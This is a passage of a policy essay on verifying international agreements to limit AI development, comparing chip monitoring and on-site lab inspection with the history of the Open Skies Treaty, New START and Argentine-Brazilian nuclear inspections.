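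| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Needs research and engineering | The strongest versions require new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare a chip's power use with its declared work | Needs research and engineering | Small violations could hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Could start with little preparation | A loyal, carefully chosen team might keep quiet |
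| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation | Employees may be able to lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other parties can't easily check a government's claims |

It will probably remain possible to evade the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. All six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and most would miss smaller projects.

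The verification layers that depend on people are stronger than they may look, because many people work on each leading model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. A company that broke its promises would have to keep a lot of people quiet. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that this protection could weaken as AI does more of the work. By mid-2026, Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's internal code.

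In MIRI's 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart reached similar conclusions. They judged that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research, but made an exception for physical inspections. Inspectors could begin visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They also thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor, attached to existing chips, in less than two years. More generally, they argued that access can often replace technology. A government that lets inspectors into a data center may not need the sophisticated instruments it would otherwise need to prove what is happening there.

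### The pilots of 2026

Two years after that report, engineers were testing some of the technology on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, was building a system to record and rerun the work of a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing was testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is sensible because a company that designs its own tests may overlook an important attack.

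In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the idea behind the sensor layer. Its researchers used equipment from Amodo to measure the current drawn by an H200 and see whether the chip was doing the work its owner had declared. The related recordings cover training, answering requests and work unrelated to AI. In some, the chip was secretly training during periods declared as ordinary service, which is a realistic way to cheat and a good test of the method. But a data center has thousands of chips, and a determined government could try to disguise their power use.

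The device that hashes a data center's traffic was still a design in 2026. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They want the finished system to work in data centers with 100,000 chips or more.

None of these projects would find a data center that inspectors didn't know about. When a commenter raised this objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online draft of the MIRI system, the reply conceded that the problem was very important but outside the proposal's scope, and added that the solutions seemed more political than technical.

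### Whole-Lab Inspection

A second response to the copying problem relies on people instead of new equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. Under this plan, called Whole-Lab Inspection, inspectors could walk around offices and data centers and question employees. They could also read, but not change, the company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

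The article argues that this would work today because the companies already monitor themselves, with most recording employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly logging their experiments. Inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records, and could use AI to search them for anything suspicious. They could then check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, or limits on which skills a company may teach a model after pretraining. According to the article, such inspections might support a slowdown for many years while engineers developed better tools.

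This is fairly convincing for the parts of a company that inspectors can see. A months-long training run would be hard to hide from people who read the team's messages and sit at the next desk. Scher and Thiergart's point about access also supports the plan.

But the inspectors would see only the laboratories they knew about. To find hidden ones, the article relies on chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which have the same weakness as the chip count. It also suggests that inspectors could use the company's own AI agents to search its records, but that would be a mistake because the company could train those agents to overlook things. Its other suggestion, an outside AI that the inspectors trust, is safer.

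The article points out that American and Russian inspectors once entered each other's bases and counted warheads. But those inspectors had much narrower access. The Americans at Votkinsk couldn't go inside the factory or read the engineers' mail.

#### Espionage

The article argues that even if a government's inspectors also spied for it, they would make little difference, because AI companies already leak information. Employees change jobs and publish research, and a foreign government can bribe them or hack the company.

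AI companies do leak secrets, but a spy gets only fragments and risks prison, while an inspector would be allowed to see almost everything, every day. And if China could already see everything inside OpenAI, it wouldn't need inspectors to find out whether OpenAI had slowed down.

Leaking a training method to a rival might be tolerable while the agreement lasted, because the method is worth less to a rival who has promised not to use it. But the rival would still know the method after the agreement ended.

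Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that the information that shows compliance often reveals other things too. Even a simple log of when chips are busy may show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are. A country that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand greater access. Better AI makes this problem worse because it can extract more secrets from the same log.

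#### Consent

The other objection is that neither country may agree. The article predicts that mass unemployment, terrorism or a loss of control over AI will frighten both governments into agreeing. It suggests that if one still refused, the other could slow it down through export controls, sabotage of its suppliers or cyberattacks on its training runs. That might work, but it would no longer be reciprocal inspection, and a country under attack would have even more reason to hide its work.

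Companies would resist too. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report because they could help other developers, so it would be very unlikely to show its code to the Chinese government voluntarily. Some of the records would also contain employees' private messages or customers' data. Governments would have to force companies to take part.

Daley recalls how two governments came close to agreeing on inspections in early 1963 and still failed. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. There were other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. The United States and China would have to settle a much larger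 question than how many visits to allow.

### What each method can check

Chip inspections are best suited to verifying a promise to limit training, because training a leading model keeps thousands of chips busy for months. But the inspectors would have to work quickly. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after the company has trained and copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning. Missile inspectors who found a violation late could still demand that the host destroy the missile, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file. Chip monitoring therefore has to be continuous, and inspectors need the right to ask questions during a run. Whole-Lab Inspection would help with training that uses too little compute to stand out, such as a short project to teach a model a banned skill.

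A limit on use is much harder to check than a limit on training, because running a model takes far fewer chips. MIRI's draft treaty allows groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the exemption is fairly safe for training. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to load the trillion-parameter model, so one stolen or hidden copy could run without breaking the chip rule. MIRI's summary suggests that monitoring every copy may be possible if companies keep the weights in a few data centers and protect them from theft, but these safeguards have to be in place before the first copy leaks.

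Inspectors would be more likely to notice heavy use, such as thousands of copies doing AI research, but they might still need to know what the copies were working on. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The model's hash matches and the company has declared the chips, so only the requests and answers reveal the violation. Whole-Lab inspectors could read these for work inside the company. Rerunning a sample could also reveal the violation without exposing everything else, provided the software can recognize a forbidden purpose.

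A promise that one model is safe is the easiest to check. Rivals could agree on an evaluation, run it on a file with a declared hash, and confirm that customers are using the same file. They wouldn't need to count chips or read anyone's messages. The result would be only as good as the evaluation, and MIRI warns in its summary that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. The result would also apply only to that file. To show a rival that it isn't keeping a more dangerous model in-house, a developer would have to open its data centers, and probably its offices as well.

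## Keeping the rules current as the technology changes

An AI developer could pass an inspection in March and release a much stronger model in June, and the inspection rules can go out of date almost as quickly. The negotiators of the Open Skies Treaty expected cameras to improve, so they let members change the technical rules without rewriting the treaty. The biggest test of this procedure was the move from film to digital cameras, which took eight years.

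### The consultative commission

Every member has to approve an ordinary amendment to the treaty and then ratify it under its own constitution. That could take a long time. Russia did not ratify the original treaty until 2001, nine years after signing it.

Article X of the *Treaty on Open Skies* provides a quicker way to update the rules through the Open Skies Consultative Commission, where the members meet monthly in Vienna. The commission can permit new kinds of sensor or sharper versions of existing ones without ratification, because these decisions don't count as amendments. It can also revise the division of costs and the rules for sharing data.

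The commission decides by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection, so a single member can block a change, even over a dispute unrelated to sensors. Spitzer reports that the commission could not make any decisions from January 2011 to July 2012, because Greece and Turkey disagreed over whether its agenda should mention Cyprus's application to join.

A member that wants to change the sensors on its aircraft must give the other members 90 days' notice. The new sensor then has to pass certification before its first observation flight, and every member may take part in the certification. If all aircraft of the same type carry identical sensors, only one of them has to be certified.

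### From film to digital

The first large digital camera for aerial mapping came out in 2000, before the treaty took effect. The members were slow to respond. According to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), their working group on sensors stopped meeting in 1997, and in 2005 flights still relied on black-and-white film and camera technology from the 1960s.

The group resumed work in February 2005. It had until the end of that year to rewrite the commission's decisions on video cameras, infrared sensors and recording media for newer technology, because all of them were due to expire then. It turned to digital cameras in 2006, according to *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty* (Orych, 2015). Film was becoming hard to buy, and by 2010 Kodak had dropped two of the three films it made for Open Skies.

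The main technical worry was that software can sharpen a digital picture after the flight, which nobody can do with a developed negative. A camera might stay within the 30-centimeter limit during certification and yield finer detail later. Some digital cameras, for example, scan the ground with two rows of detectors offset by half a pixel, and combining the rows nearly doubles the resolution. The experts found no physical way to disable this feature and eventually banned all optical cameras that scan line by line.

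Other cameras stitch several overlapping pictures into one. Polish experts tested whether the overlaps were sharper than the rest of the picture. Almost 110 observers made more than 2,000 readings. These showed no difference, so the group accepted the cameras.

The commission approved the rules for digital cameras in May 2010, and put the cameras in the treaty's existing category of video cameras (Spitzer 2019, *Cooperative transparency*). As with film, both sides supervise the processing and copying after a flight, but they must also check that the staff have erased the raw data.

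Russia was the first member to present a digital camera for certification. Fifty-eight experts from 22 countries came to examine it in September 2013. The first observation flight with the camera took place over Poland in July 2014.

### The American objections

The United States caused much of the delay between the certification and the first flight. It had promoted digital cameras since 2005 under the slogan "faster, cheaper, better," but took eight months to sign the certification document for Russia's camera. Spitzer writes that some American agencies suspected the camera would gather too much information. TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reported the approval in June 2014. Six years later, Russia's Foreign Ministry was still complaining, in a question-and-answer document also called *Treaty on Open Skies*, that the Americans had been the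 only ones to refuse and had given no explanation.

The argument resumed when Russia wanted to use a digital camera on a larger aircraft, the Tu-154. Russia submitted the technical data on February 22, 2016, which began a review of at least 120 days, according to UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*. In March, Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that digital techniques gave Russia "a significant advantage" in studying American bases, ports and infrastructure.

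*The case for Open Skies*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes this as surprising. Members had discussed digital cameras for a decade, and the United States was developing its own. Officials from the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had said that the Russian sensors were within the treaty's scope. The United States approved the aircraft on June 28.

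Two years later Russia presented a new aircraft, the Tu-214, with a camera that members had already approved for two other planes. Of the 23 countries at the certification, only the United States refused to sign (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*). It gave no reason that day. A week later an American official told senators that the government had needed to consult more technical experts, and the United States approved the plane before the end of the month.

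The American worry had some basis. The new digital cameras recorded color, and analysts could work on the pictures directly by computer. Near-infrared pictures can also help expose vehicles hidden under cut branches, because they distinguish living plants from dying ones. Russia still couldn't make out smaller objects than before, because the 30-centimeter limit on sharpness applied to film and digital cameras alike. The time to object to the other improvements was before the commission agreed on the rules in 2010. By 2013 Russia had built a camera to meet those rules.

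The United States never used its own digital cameras under the treaty. It hired a contractor in 2016 to install them on two aircraft. In April 2020 one aircraft was still in testing and the estimated cost had risen from $36.6 million to $43.9 million, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet* (2020). The United States left the treaty that November.

### What the flights were still worth

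Commercial satellites had meanwhile surpassed the cameras on the treaty flights. *The Treaty on Open Skies*, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, notes that anyone could buy satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimeters. Supporters of withdrawal argued that the flights had become unnecessary, since people could download such pictures in seconds. The Arms Control Association reports that critics saw a contradiction, because if satellite pictures were just as good, Russia could hardly be using the flights to get irreplaceable images of American infrastructure.

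According to the Congressional Research Service, some American officials worried that better cameras could help Russia make up for weaknesses in its own satellites. Others replied that Russia could buy sharper pictures from satellite companies.

The flights still had practical advantages. An aircraft can fly under clouds, and its crew can photograph 30 to 50 military sites on one trip. Germany paid about €50,000 per flight to rent Sweden's aircraft, which Spitzer says was less than the price of 30 to 50 high-resolution satellite images. The joint processing also made the pictures hard to dispute. SWP (2020), a German research institute, added that only a few members had their own reconnaissance satellites.

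So the two sides were partly talking about different countries, those with satellites and those without. The commission had the power to allow sharper cameras, which would have made the flights more useful to everyone. It never did, and it probably could not have reached consensus, because the United States was already uneasy about Russian cameras with 30-centimeter resolution.

### How quickly AI rules would go out of date

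AI developers could not wait eight years to update a rule. In 2026, Britain tested Mythos 5 only about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. If inspectors had begun a 120-day review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, when Britain tested it, they would have finished in November, two months after OpenAI announced Astra.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. In 2020 the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. An agreement that required inspections of any model scoring above 80% would at first have covered only the leading models. Later it would have covered almost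 every serious model, and the test could no longer show which ones were the most capable.

This is a particular problem for safety claims. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities fall below some dangerous level. A low score on a hard test supports that claim, but once a model passes every available test, the company can't use those tests to show the limits of the model's abilities. The post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. A model would be less likely to pass all of these, but they would make a poor basis for an agreement because nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is.

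A developer can also change a model after inspectors have tested it. Further training alters the weights, which a hash would reveal. But the developer could connect the model to the internet or give it better software tools without changing the weights, so the hash would stay the same.

### Why a fixed compute threshold fails

A compute threshold looks sturdier than a test score, because nobody has to judge what the model can do. The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose this algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only

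10²⁶ / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

operations a year from now, and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after that. If an agreement covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a developer could wait a year and train the same model without any inspection.

The smaller run would also be easier to hide. At the speed assumed earlier, a data center with 10,000 H100 chips would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 19 days for 1.7 × 10²⁵. Inspectors who visited every few months could miss the whole run.

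A training compute threshold of 10²⁶ would already have missed many models in 2026. Kaplan wrote that December that Anthropic had used less compute than this to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

The parties could lower the threshold to keep up, by about 14% a month in this example, but they would have to know how fast efficiency was improving. The leading developers know their own improvements best and have commercial reasons to keep them secret. The pace can also change abruptly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. A timetable based on the previous two years would have fallen behind almost immediately.

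A lower threshold would also catch more harmless work. A university using older methods might spend 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations on a model far weaker than one a frontier developer could train with the same number.

### Four ways to keep up

| Remedy | Cost to the inspected developer | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds with expiry dates | Repeated negotiations, and inspections of smaller training runs if the threshold falls | Some Open Skies technical decisions had expiry dates |
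| A technical body that decides by majority | Rivals can outvote it on how they inspect it | None in Open Skies; the Montreal Protocol on ozone has a voting rule |
| Retesting after defined changes | Staff time, and perhaps a delay, for each major update | Open Skies requires certification of new sensors |
| Continuous monitoring, with visits as backup | Constant exposure of its work and commercial secrets | The INF Treaty combined factory monitoring with visits to bases |

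#### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes the parties reconsider a rule, as it did in 2005, but they may fail to agree on a new one. For example, Germany bought an aircraft with a thermal camera, a kind of sensor that members had always meant to allow. Spitzer reports that by 2019 the old decision on certifying infrared scanners was no longer in force, so Germany could not certify its camera until the commission agreed on a new procedure. The US Congress had made agreement less likely in 2018 by restricting funding for American representatives to approve infrared sensors unless the president certified that Russia was fully complying with the treaty.

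If a compute threshold simply expired, a developer that wanted no limit could stall until the deadline. It would be better for the threshold to tighten automatically, for example by falling to a sixth of its previous level each year unless all the parties agreed on a different number. But if efficiency had only tripled that year, a party that liked the stricter limit could refuse to correct it.

#### Majority decisions

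Majority rule would have approved Russia's aircraft immediately in 2018, when the count was 22 to 1. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that governments will sometimes accept such a rule, although its votes don't give anyone access to a rival's secrets. If its members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all members.

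In the earlier example of four developers, B, C and D could vote to inspect A, the leader, more closely, and A would then probably leave. The developers could instead let a majority replace outdated tests and adjust thresholds within a set range, but require everyone's consent to expand what inspectors may see. Majority voting wouldn't help the United States and China unless they added neutral members, and they would then have to agree on who was neutral.

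#### Retesting

The closest precedent for retesting is the certification of new sensors under the Open Skies Treaty, which can take considerable work and time. A Russian official said that his country had run about 300 flight and ground tests of its digital equipment over three years, according to Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*. Germany received its new aircraft in June 2019 and hoped to certify it in the fall of 2020, but it was still not ready for treaty flights at the end of 2021, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

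An AI agreement would have to define which changes require a new test. If the rule covered any update that adds at least 10% to a model's training compute, a developer could add 9% at a time and nearly double the total in eight updates without triggering it. The parties should therefore measure each change from the last version that inspectors tested. They should also require a new test when a developer gives the model important new tools or removes a safeguard.

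If each test took the 20 business days in the European code of practice, waiting for the result would be a heavy burden on a company that releases a major model every two or three months. A short test could be enough for small updates, followed by a full test only if it showed a surprising improvement.

#### Continuous monitoring

Monitors who are always present don't have to predict which changes will matter. Embedded evaluators could notice a new training method while the company was still testing it, and equipment on the cables could record a training run that lasted only 19 days. Inspectors would then visit only when the records left something unexplained.

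But the parties can't use monitoring to decide where to set a limit. The dimensions of the banned missile at Votkinsk didn't change, but AI monitors would see more and more activity that the parties hadn't thought of when they wrote the rules. The equipment would also need updating whenever the developer installed a new kind of chip, and each update could lead to a dispute like the one over Russia's cameras.

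Retesting is probably the best place for rival developers to start. It places little burden on a company whose model hasn't changed, and it doesn't require a rival's staff to be there all year. A threshold that tightens automatically could determine which models need a test. Developers could also borrow advance notice and announce a large training run when it begins, which would give inspectors weeks or months to prepare new tests before the model was finished.

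## Refusal, disputes and withdrawal

A host can refuse entry to inspectors who have spent weeks preparing a test. Open Skies Treaty members argued about restricted and refused flights throughout the treaty's history, and the two most powerful members, the United States and Russia, eventually left.

### When a host may refuse

Article VIII of the *Treaty on Open Skies* lets a host prohibit a flight that breaks the treaty's rules, or one whose team arrives more than 24 hours late. The host must write down its reasons immediately and send all the other members an explanation within seven days. A prohibited flight doesn't count against either country's quota. A visiting team that turns down a flight because it objects to the host's changes must also explain its decision to all the other members.

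Some of the host's rights during the flight depend on exact numbers. If bad weather forces the crew below the minimum height for a sensor, the host can forbid them to use it. If they have to go more than 50 kilometers off their route, the host can forbid them to use any sensor beyond that point. Both sides can read height and distance from the instruments, so there is little to argue about.

It is harder to settle whether a host had good reason to prohibit a flight. Any member can complain to the consultative commission, but it decides by consensus, so the host can block a finding against itself. The visitors keep their quota and can try again, though whatever they wanted to photograph may have moved by then.

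Under Article XV, a member can leave the treaty by giving six months' notice, and it doesn't have to give a reason. Canada and Hungary, which keep the treaty's official records, must call a conference of the members 30 to 60 days after they receive the notice. The members can discuss the effects of the withdrawal but can't prevent it.

### The limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarized part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, reports that Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometers in 2014. Russia said a Polish flight that year had endangered civil aircraft. According to a Russian paper quoted by Reif and Bugos (2020) in *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*, the Polish crew had flown back and forth, disrupting the region's only international airport.

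The United States and others replied that the limit broke the treaty and made it harder to watch an important military area. The loss of coverage was fairly small. Russia said a flight could still photograph 77% to 98% of the region, and the online magazine Riddle judged that 500 kilometers was barely too short to cover all of it.

The United States responded in 2017, according to Davis, by announcing a limit on Russian flights over Hawaii, the home of its Pacific Fleet, and no longer letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the new limit was 900 kilometers, about half the distance of a Russian flight there that October. The United States also restricted flights over Alaska. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that Russia then reduced the number of air bases American flights could use, starting on January 1, 2018.

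Russia later complained that its crews could observe only 2.7% of Alaska. The comparison was misleading because Alaska is more than 100 times the size of Kaliningrad, but it shows how hard it is to agree on what counts as an equal response. A limit of 900 kilometers sounds more generous than one of 500, but whether it is depends on the size of the territories.

In February 2020 Russia allowed the United States, Estonia and Lithuania to fly 505 kilometers over Kaliningrad. The American ambassador to the OSCE, the European security organization that hosts the commission, called the flight "very cooperative." Another American official, Christopher Ford, said that a slightly longer flight did not change the basic problem, because Russia treated its obligations as "guidelines or options." Davis suggests that Russia may have timed the concession to influence the American debate about leaving the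 treaty, but the United States left anyway.

The American restrictions did not restore the lost coverage of Kaliningrad. They gave Russia a grievance of its own, and by 2018 each country could defend its restrictions by pointing to the other's.

### The border with Georgia

The dispute over Georgia concerned a rule that flights may not come within 10 kilometers of the border with a country outside the treaty, because that country has not agreed to be photographed. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognized two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent, and from 2010 it refused to allow flights within 10 kilometers of its border with them. Most other members thought the rule did not apply, because they considered the regions part of Georgia, which had joined the treaty.

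The practical loss was again small because, as Riddle points out, a panoramic camera at the right height can photograph places more than 10 kilometers away. But Georgia could not accept a rule that treated part of its territory as a foreign country. In 2012 it banned all Russian flights and stopped its own flights over Russia. Russia offered in 2018 to lift its restriction if Georgia admitted Russian flights, but the two had not agreed by the end of 2020.

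That dispute also led to the 2018 deadlock over quotas, in which members with no part in the quarrel lost their flights too. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) blamed Georgia's "destructive position" and credited Russia with ending the deadlock.

Camera experts could not have settled the dispute over whether Abkhazia was a country. AI developers could similarly disagree about whether a subsidiary, a joint venture or a rented data center belongs to the company that agreed to inspections. They would do better to list every covered company and site by name and agree that a site stays on the list during an ownership dispute.

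### Turkey and the canceled flight

Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border in November 2015. Russia then asked to fly over Turkey from February 2 to 5, 2016, but the flight never took place.

According to the *Statement of the Spokesman of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Turkey* (2016), Turkey and Russia could not agree on a mission plan. The ministry added that a Russian flight in December had gone ahead with changes Turkey suggested, and that all members knew about Russia's own restrictions.

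Russia accused Turkey of hiding military activity near Syria. TASS reported that Russia's deputy defense minister, Anatoly Antonov, said Turkey had earlier closed other sites to observation. It had closed the positions of its Patriot air defense missiles in 2013, and in December 2015 it had closed airspace along the Syrian border and an airfield that NATO aircraft used.

The treaty's text supports Russia on one point, which is that the visitors decide whether to call off the flight if the two sides can't agree on a plan. In its statement, Turkey did not say who had ended the talks or why. Without seeing the rejected plans, though, an outsider can't tell whether Turkey was hiding something or had a real concern about safety near a war. Russia was also in a poor position to demand strict compliance while it limited flights over Kaliningrad.

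In September 2019, Russia refused to allow the part of an American and Canadian flight that would have passed over a large military exercise called TSENTR. It cited flight safety and said the United States had rejected another time slot. A later flight might have been safe, but it could easily have missed the exercise, so a delay can be as bad as a refusal when an observer wants to see something temporary.

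These were exceptions, since members made more than 1,500 flights in all. Davis writes that members normally resolved their disagreements in the commission. Four American senators recalled in 2020 that diplomacy had also settled an earlier dispute over Russian limits on flights above Chechnya.

Unlike the crew that missed the exercise, AI inspectors could examine a developer's hashed chip records after the event. An agreement could therefore let a host postpone a visit for a real emergency, such as a security breach, if the host preserved the records for the whole period and offered a new date within a few days. A host that also refused to preserve its records would look much more suspicious.

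### The American withdrawal

On May 21, 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. He cited Russia's restrictions on observation flights and alleged that Russia appeared to be using its own flights to help select targets for precision weapons in the United States and Europe. Russia denied violating the treaty. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who then led the US Navy's nuclear missile program, had told Congress in 2016 that the flights were "of only incremental value" to Russian intelligence.

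European governments mostly agreed with the American complaints but not with the decision to withdraw. Twelve of them issued a joint statement expressing regret about the withdrawal and concern about Russia's conduct, and promised to keep carrying out the treaty. The European Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, argued that leaving was no way to fix another member's violations.

Canada and Hungary held the required conference by video on July 6. It brought together 188 representatives of the 34 members, according to the OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty discusses U.S. intent* (2020). Pompeo had said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, so the notice period could have been a last chance to negotiate, but neither country changed its position enough for the United States to stay.

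Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator, proposed that the remaining members stop the treaty's clock at one minute to midnight on November 21 so that the next American president could cancel the withdrawal. Members reportedly discussed this in Vienna but did not do it, according to *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020). The United States left on November 22. Two Democratic members of Congress complained that the administration had broken a law requiring it to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. When President Trump signed that law, he argued that such provisions raised constitutional concerns.

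The United States had flown over Russia about three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States. A former senior official said Americans had used the flights to photograph Russian railways and to preview sites they would later inspect under nuclear treaties. The United States kept those photographs when it left, Russia kept its photographs of American bases, and neither side could have taken back what the other had learned from them.

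### Russia's demand and departure

After the American withdrawal, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. On November 12, ten days before the withdrawal took effect, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov set two conditions for Russia to stay. The remaining members had to promise in writing that they would not use the presence of American bases as a reason to close any territory to flights, and that they would not give Washington data from flights over Russia.

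Russia had a legitimate concern that the United States, which would soon lose its right to the pictures, could still get them from its allies. Many of the countries taking the pictures were also in NATO and shared intelligence with the United States every day. Even a signed promise not to share the pictures would have been nearly impossible to check.

Graef describes how the negotiations broke down. Russia submitted a proposal to the commission on December 11, 2020, and members planned to discuss it on January 25. On December 22 Russia demanded that they accept it before January 1. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum on December 30 but offered to keep talking. Russia announced on January 15, 2021 that it would begin preparing to leave.

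Russian officials suggested for several months that Russia might stay in the treaty if the United States returned. As a candidate, President Joe Biden had criticized the American withdrawal, but rejoining would normally have required two-thirds approval from the Senate. In March, his State Department told allies that rejoining would send the "wrong message" while Russia was violating the treaty. On May 27, the department told Russia that the United States would not return. Russia gave formal notice on June 18 and left on December 18.

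Each government had some grounds for blaming the other. Russia was the first to restrict flights, but the United States was the first to withdraw, against the advice of the allies it said it was protecting.

AI companies have alliances too. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. If Google left an inspection agreement while Anthropic stayed, OpenAI might worry that its test results would reach Google anyway. Members would have to decide in advance what a remaining member may tell a former one. They could also bar staff who work on joint projects with the former member from seeing inspection results. This would be easier to check than a general promise of secrecy, because members could compare lists of names.

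### What remains of Open Skies

The 32 remaining members of the Open Skies Treaty still meet every month, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. But the two withdrawals removed about 80% of the territory the treaty covered. Russia had carried out 646 of the treaty's 1,580 flights and received another 449.

Many of the remaining members are allies with little reason to inspect one another. Canada used to make more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus. In 2021 some members applied for flights over Russia in 2022, although Russia would have left by then. The members ended the year without agreeing on quotas.

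Belarus is still a member, but it relied on Russian aircraft and has none of its own. In *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, the diplomat Vasily Pavlov says that Belarus asked Germany and Romania about using one of their aircraft, and that they replied that talks were impossible under current military and political conditions. NATO members have also closed their airspace to Belarus. Belarus therefore can't use its legal right to inspect them.

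An AI agreement could decline in the same way. If the two leading developers left, the others could go on inspecting each other without learning about the models that worried them most. The members might therefore agree in advance to renegotiate if companies with more than a certain share of their combined compute left. The smaller companies would then have to decide whether to keep limits that no longer protected them.

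### How New START inspections ended

New START had stronger inspections than Open Skies and only two parties, but it also did not survive the breakdown in relations between the United States and Russia. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it would not allow inspections to resume. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented Russian inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. The United States denied this.

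Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission that November, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation. On February 21, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty had rules for withdrawal but none for suspension. Russia said it would still stay within the treaty's limits on weapons.

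The United States responded by no longer sending Russia its half-yearly figures and, later, its notices about missile movements. It described these measures as reversible, but they did not persuade Russia to return. Neither country inspected the other again before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

For three years, Russia promised to obey limits that the United States could no longer check on the ground. American satellites could still count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. An AI company could similarly shut out inspectors while still promising to limit training. Its rivals would be able to check even less, because satellites can't see what a chip is computing.

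The quarrel over warhead inspections was mostly about Ukraine, and better inspection rules would probably not have prevented it. A dispute over trade, Taiwan or a stolen model could also stop inspections between American and Chinese developers. Settling small complaints quickly may delay this, but an agreement should specify what happens if inspections stop.

### Why Argentina and Brazil still inspect each other

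Argentina and Brazil have had a reciprocal inspection arrangement since 1991. They were regional rivals, and both had built secret uranium enrichment plants that could have led to nuclear weapons. They set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro. Inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear facilities. They work for ABACC during inspections, so they report to a body that both governments run.

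Argentina and Brazil had started to trust each other before the inspections began. They settled a dispute over hydroelectric dams in 1979, and both returned to civilian government in the 1980s. Their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. Neither country had a nuclear arsenal to protect or any reason to fear that an inspector would find a weakness that could decide a war.

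Argentina and Brazil also had a reason to stay that did not depend on goodwill between them. A further agreement in December 1991 connected their system to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out its own checks alongside ABACC. Both countries have resisted the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control much of the trade in nuclear technology, accepted the ABACC system as an alternative to the protocol when members consider selling enrichment technology. Leaving would put that advantage at risk and alarm a country's suppliers as well as its neighbor.

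The agency has survived some bad relations between leaders, including the open hostility between Argentina's Javier Milei and Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. But it has not faced anything like the war in Ukraine, so its survival doesn't prove that the same design would have saved Open Skies.

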